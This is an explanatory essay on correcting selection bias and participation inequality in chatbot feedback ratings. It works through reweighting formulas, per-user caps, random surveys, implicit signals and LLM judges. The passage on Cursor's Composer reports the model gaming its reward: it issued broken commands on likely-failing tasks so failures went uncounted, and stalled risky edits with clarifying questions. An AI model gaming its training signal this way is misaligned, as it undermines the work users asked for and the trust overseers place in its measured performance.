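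Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers concern homework and 20% concern relationships. Users rate 1% of the homework answers, and 50% of those ratings are positive. They rate 4% of the relationship answers, and 90% of those ratings are positive. Both topics then supply the same number of ratings, so the plain average is 70% positive. Weighting each topic by its share of answers gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%.

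This does nothing about people who rate mainly when they are annoyed. Take a topic with 1,000 answers, 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, 40% of the answers were good. But if satisfied users rate 6% of the time and dissatisfied users 18%, the same counts would come from 667 good answers and 333 bad ones. In general, if p is the positive share of the ratings and dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to rate, the true approval rate is

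κp / (1 − p + κp).

The ratings determine p but not κ, and collecting more of them does not help. Morandi and Viswanathan therefore make assumptions about the missing information. In their best version, they start by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, and they let both figures vary by topic.

### A test on simulated users

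The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each prompt from 1 to 10. They counted scores of 7 or more as good, which made 62.5% of the answers good. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated some topics more often than others and bad answers more often than good ones. The table shows how many percentage points each estimate was from the truth.

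| Maximum ratio of rating rates, bad to good answers | Plain average | Reweighted by topic only | Reweighted, with assumed rating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

Morandi and Viswanathan report that the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points, but the 25 is apparently a misprint for 2.5. The version with assumed rates was off by 4 to 13 points. Four versions without assumed rates were off by 22 to 33 points at a ratio of 10 to 1. Reweighting by topic alone removed only about a quarter of the error whenever annoyed users rated more. When annoyed users did not rate more, the assumed rates made the estimate worse than the plain average.

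The test also favored the method, because the method's assumptions suited the simulated users. The researchers drew the rating rate for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, and the method assumes the midpoint, 7%. The method did best at 3 to 1 and 10 to 1, where the typical simulated ratios (about 1.7 and 3.2) lie on either side of the assumed 2.5.

A real company would have to find its own figures. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the product's counts, on the working assumption that about half of the answers are good, so that κ is the number of thumbs-down divided by the number of thumbs-up. But putting that value into the formula above gives an approval rate of exactly 50%, whatever the counts are. The researchers reply that their ranges around the assumed values are wide enough to cover any plausible quality, which they take to be 30% to 70%. In the sample that Chatterji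 and colleagues drew, 86% of ChatGPT's thumbs were positive. Under the shortcut, this would mean that half of the answers were good and satisfied users were six times as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones. It could equally mean that 86% of the answers were good and everybody rated at the same rate.

The method's 95% ranges contained the true value in all 50 repetitions of the main test, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide. One ran from 38% to 72%, so a company could not tell from it whether most of its users were satisfied. The simulated users in that test also rated about 17% of answers, compared with an estimated 0.13% of ChatGPT's messages. The sorting step dropped 49% of the answers because they fitted no topic.

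To show how large the problem is in practice, Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34% when they put its true quality at 83%. The figures come from an earlier filing that Morandi co-wrote, *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), so they are not independent evidence. Morandi and Viswanathan describe the 83% as "recovered", which suggests it was estimated rather than measured directly.

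The formula's main gap on participation inequality is that it has no term for individual users. Someone who leaves 200 ratings in one topic counts 200 times there, and the model treats those ratings as independent, so its ranges are too narrow. In the invented example of 10,000 raters, if all the clicks fell in one topic, the flattering answer would keep its 60% after the correction. The method would help if frequent raters were concentrated in a few topics, because it would reduce the weight of those topics to their share of traffic. But traffic is measured in answers, so heavy users would still count more than others. The researchers also assume that all feedback is honest.

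### Capping and weighting each user

A per-user cap directly limits how many clicks count from each user. In the invented example, 100 frequent raters click 200 times each and 9,900 others click twice each. The plain answer's approval stays at 50% under any cap.

| Most clicks counted per person | Clicks kept | Approve the flattering answer | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 39,800 | 60% | 392 |
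| 50 | 24,800 | 48% | about 2,120 |
| 5 | 20,300 | 41% | about 9,790 |

With a cap of 5, pooled approval falls almost to the 40% average over people, and the effective number of raters comes close to the actual 10,000. Any cap of 65 or lower would reverse the result and put the plain answer ahead, so a strict cap mainly improves precision.

The cap of 5 discards 49% of the clicks, all of them from frequent raters. BookCrossing's most active members voted for obscure titles, and if frequent raters likewise ask about subjects that few others raise, the company loses much of its evidence on those subjects. It could apply the cap separately to each topic, but someone active in forty topics would then have forty times the allowance of someone active in one. The company also has to decide which five clicks to keep from each person. Keeping the first five would favour early impressions, while a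 random five would be drawn from the whole period.

Rules for choosing which examples to keep under a per-person cap can introduce a new bias. *It's My Data Too* (2025), a study of privacy in machine learning, examines caps on how many training examples one person can contribute to when an example may involve several people. Rules that try to keep as many examples as possible tend to favour examples involving few people, but in the paper's tests, examples involving many people were often better training data.

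A company can keep every click by giving each one from user i a weight of 1/nᵢ, where nᵢ is that user's number of clicks. The fitted approval rate is then the simple average of the pᵢ, so each person counts once. Film and shopping recommenders offer a precedent. According to *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025), the recommender LightGCN draws the same number of training samples from every user, however active. The paper also proposes sampling users in proportion to nᵢ^α, so that each interaction counts equally at α = 1 and each user counts equally at α = 0. In the invented example, setting α to one half would lower approval of the flattering answer to about 44%.

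Equal weights have drawbacks too. One accidental click from someone who never rates again would count as much as 200 considered ratings from another user. Occasional raters are also probably the most selective about what they rate, as they were on Yelp. Caps and weights both need a pseudonym that links one person's ratings, and anyone with several accounts can get around them.

OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, uses a mild form of weighting in Xiaobu, an assistant with over 150 million monthly users. When someone opens Xiaobu, it suggests questions to ask, and OPPO trains the model that writes them on whether people tap one. The training method is a weighted version of KTO. As Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *InitGen*, the company sorts users into groups by how active they have been and gives each group's records a weight of

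σ(average click-through rate − the group's click-through rate) + 0.5,

with both rates in percentage points and σ the S-shaped curve from KTO. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and OPPO dilutes it further by taking the geometric mean with a second weight, which reflects confidence in the record. If that second weight were the same for everyone, even the most extreme values would lower the flattering answer's approval only from 60% to about 55% in the invented example.

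Together, OPPO's changes raised the click-through rate from 0.95% to 1.61%, but this figure does not isolate the effect of the activity weight. The rate is also an average over suggestions, so the gain mostly reflects people who open the assistant often. To check that the weights worked as intended, OPPO would have to compare results for active and less active users.

Caps and weights only redistribute influence among people who give feedback. Even among the BlenderBot users who agreed to share their conversations, 69% never rated a message. A company that weights its raters equally assumes that the people who never rate resemble those who do, and it has no data to check this.

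### Asking people at random

To learn about people who never click a rating button, a company has to ask them. It would choose accounts at random, then pick one recent answer from each and ask the user whether it was good. Choosing answers at random instead would bring in mostly heavy users. If all 1,000 people in such a sample replied, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, however many users the product had.

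Many would not reply. If a share a of those asked respond, and a share p of them approve, the approval rate among everyone asked lies somewhere between

ap and ap + (1 − a).

If 90% of the users asked respond and 60% of those approve, the approval rate among everyone asked is between 54% and 64%. If only 30% respond, it is between 18% and 88%. These extremes assume that everyone who stayed silent would have given the same answer, so the truth is likely to be nearer the middle. But in Karaman's study of hotel guests, people with strong feelings responded more readily even when the company asked. Payment or repeated reminders would raise the response rate, but payment costs money and reminders annoy people. People who have stopped using the product may have to be asked by email, which they can ignore.

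Even a sample too small to train a model by itself can measure the bias in the thumbs. Suppose people judge 80% of randomly chosen answers good, while 0.12% of all answers receive a thumbs-up and 0.02% a thumbs-down. Satisfied users must then be rating 0.15% of the answers they like, and dissatisfied users 0.10% of those they dislike. Morandi and Viswanathan had to assume these two rates. They recommend checking their method's estimate against a small "anchor set" of answers whose quality people have judged. If paid staff judge the anchor set, though, it would show their opinions rather than those of users, which only a random sample of users can show.

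### Signals that need no rating

Behaviour is a cheaper source of information about people who never rate. Cursor, a code editor, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains the suggestion model on these decisions, which it collects from more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

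0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training encourages the model to make a suggestion only when that chance exceeds 25%. Cursor releases an updated model to its users and gathers the data for the next update within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Everyone who sees a suggestion here in effect rates it by carrying on with their work, so selection by willingness to rate mostly disappears, but inequality of use remains. Jain does not mention weights for individual users, so someone who codes all day presumably supplies far more of the training signal than someone who codes at weekends. Suppose a tenth of users make 90% of the requests and accept a suggestion 30% of the time, while everyone else accepts it 10% of the time. Pooled acceptance is 28%, above the threshold, so training favours showing the suggestion. Averaged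 over people, acceptance is only 12%, and most of them would find the suggestion a distraction. The model can avoid distracting them only if the code on the screen shows which kind of user is typing.

In March 2026 the company extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they use signals such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. At first they discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, until the researchers noticed it was editing less and changed the reward. Leaving some answers out of the training data can therefore bias the model's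 behaviour as well as the estimate of its quality, and thumbs ratings leave out nearly all answers.

Satisfaction is harder to infer from chat than from code, because most conversations contain no clear act of acceptance. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that people copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good conversational reply. Counting every uncopied answer as a failure would train a chatbot towards whatever people like to copy. Their method instead estimates how likely the user was to be satisfied with each answer and how likely a satisfied user was to copy it. The difficulty resembles Cisco's, since a 20% copying rate could mean that 40% were satisfied and half of them copied, or that 80% were satisfied and a quarter of them copied. The researchers prove that the method is unbiased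 if these estimates are right, but they tested it on simulated copying, so its accuracy on real users is unknown.

### Why keep the ratings at all

Given these difficulties, a company might prefer to have another model judge the answers, since a model can rate any number of them on any topic. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a reason not to rely on that alone. They took good answers to difficult questions and had a model insert a fault, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. Another model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated user's complaint. They repeated the test with complaints from real conversations, and a model judged whether each revision had fixed the fault.

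| | Larger model, no feedback | Larger model, with feedback | Smaller model, no feedback | Smaller model, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted faults fixed | 86% | 96% | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints resolved | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked a strong model to choose the better of the two revisions in the real cases where only the one made with feedback had solved the problem. It picked the successful revision in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. In the tests with inserted faults, judges were less accurate on faults they could not have fixed without help, and revisions made without feedback more often changed only the style. So a judge misses some of the same problems as the model it is judging, and users can see some of what both miss.

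The experiment used written complaints, which carry much more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the version closest to a thumbs-down, models were told only that their answer was wrong. This raised the share of inserted faults fixed by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. The experiment also had models revise single answers and did not train them, although the researchers expect the result to carry over. The figures for real complaints are less reliable than those for inserted faults, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether a revision had worked (a kappa of 0.24).

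Before the test on real conversations, a model sorted the complaints into those that should change the answer for everyone and those that reflected one person's wishes, such as a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 48% were of the first kind. A cap makes sense for personal complaints, but a company has no reason to discard a report of faulty code because the same person has already sent 199 others. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show which kind of complaint it is, but a short list of reasons, like the one BlenderBot offered, could help.
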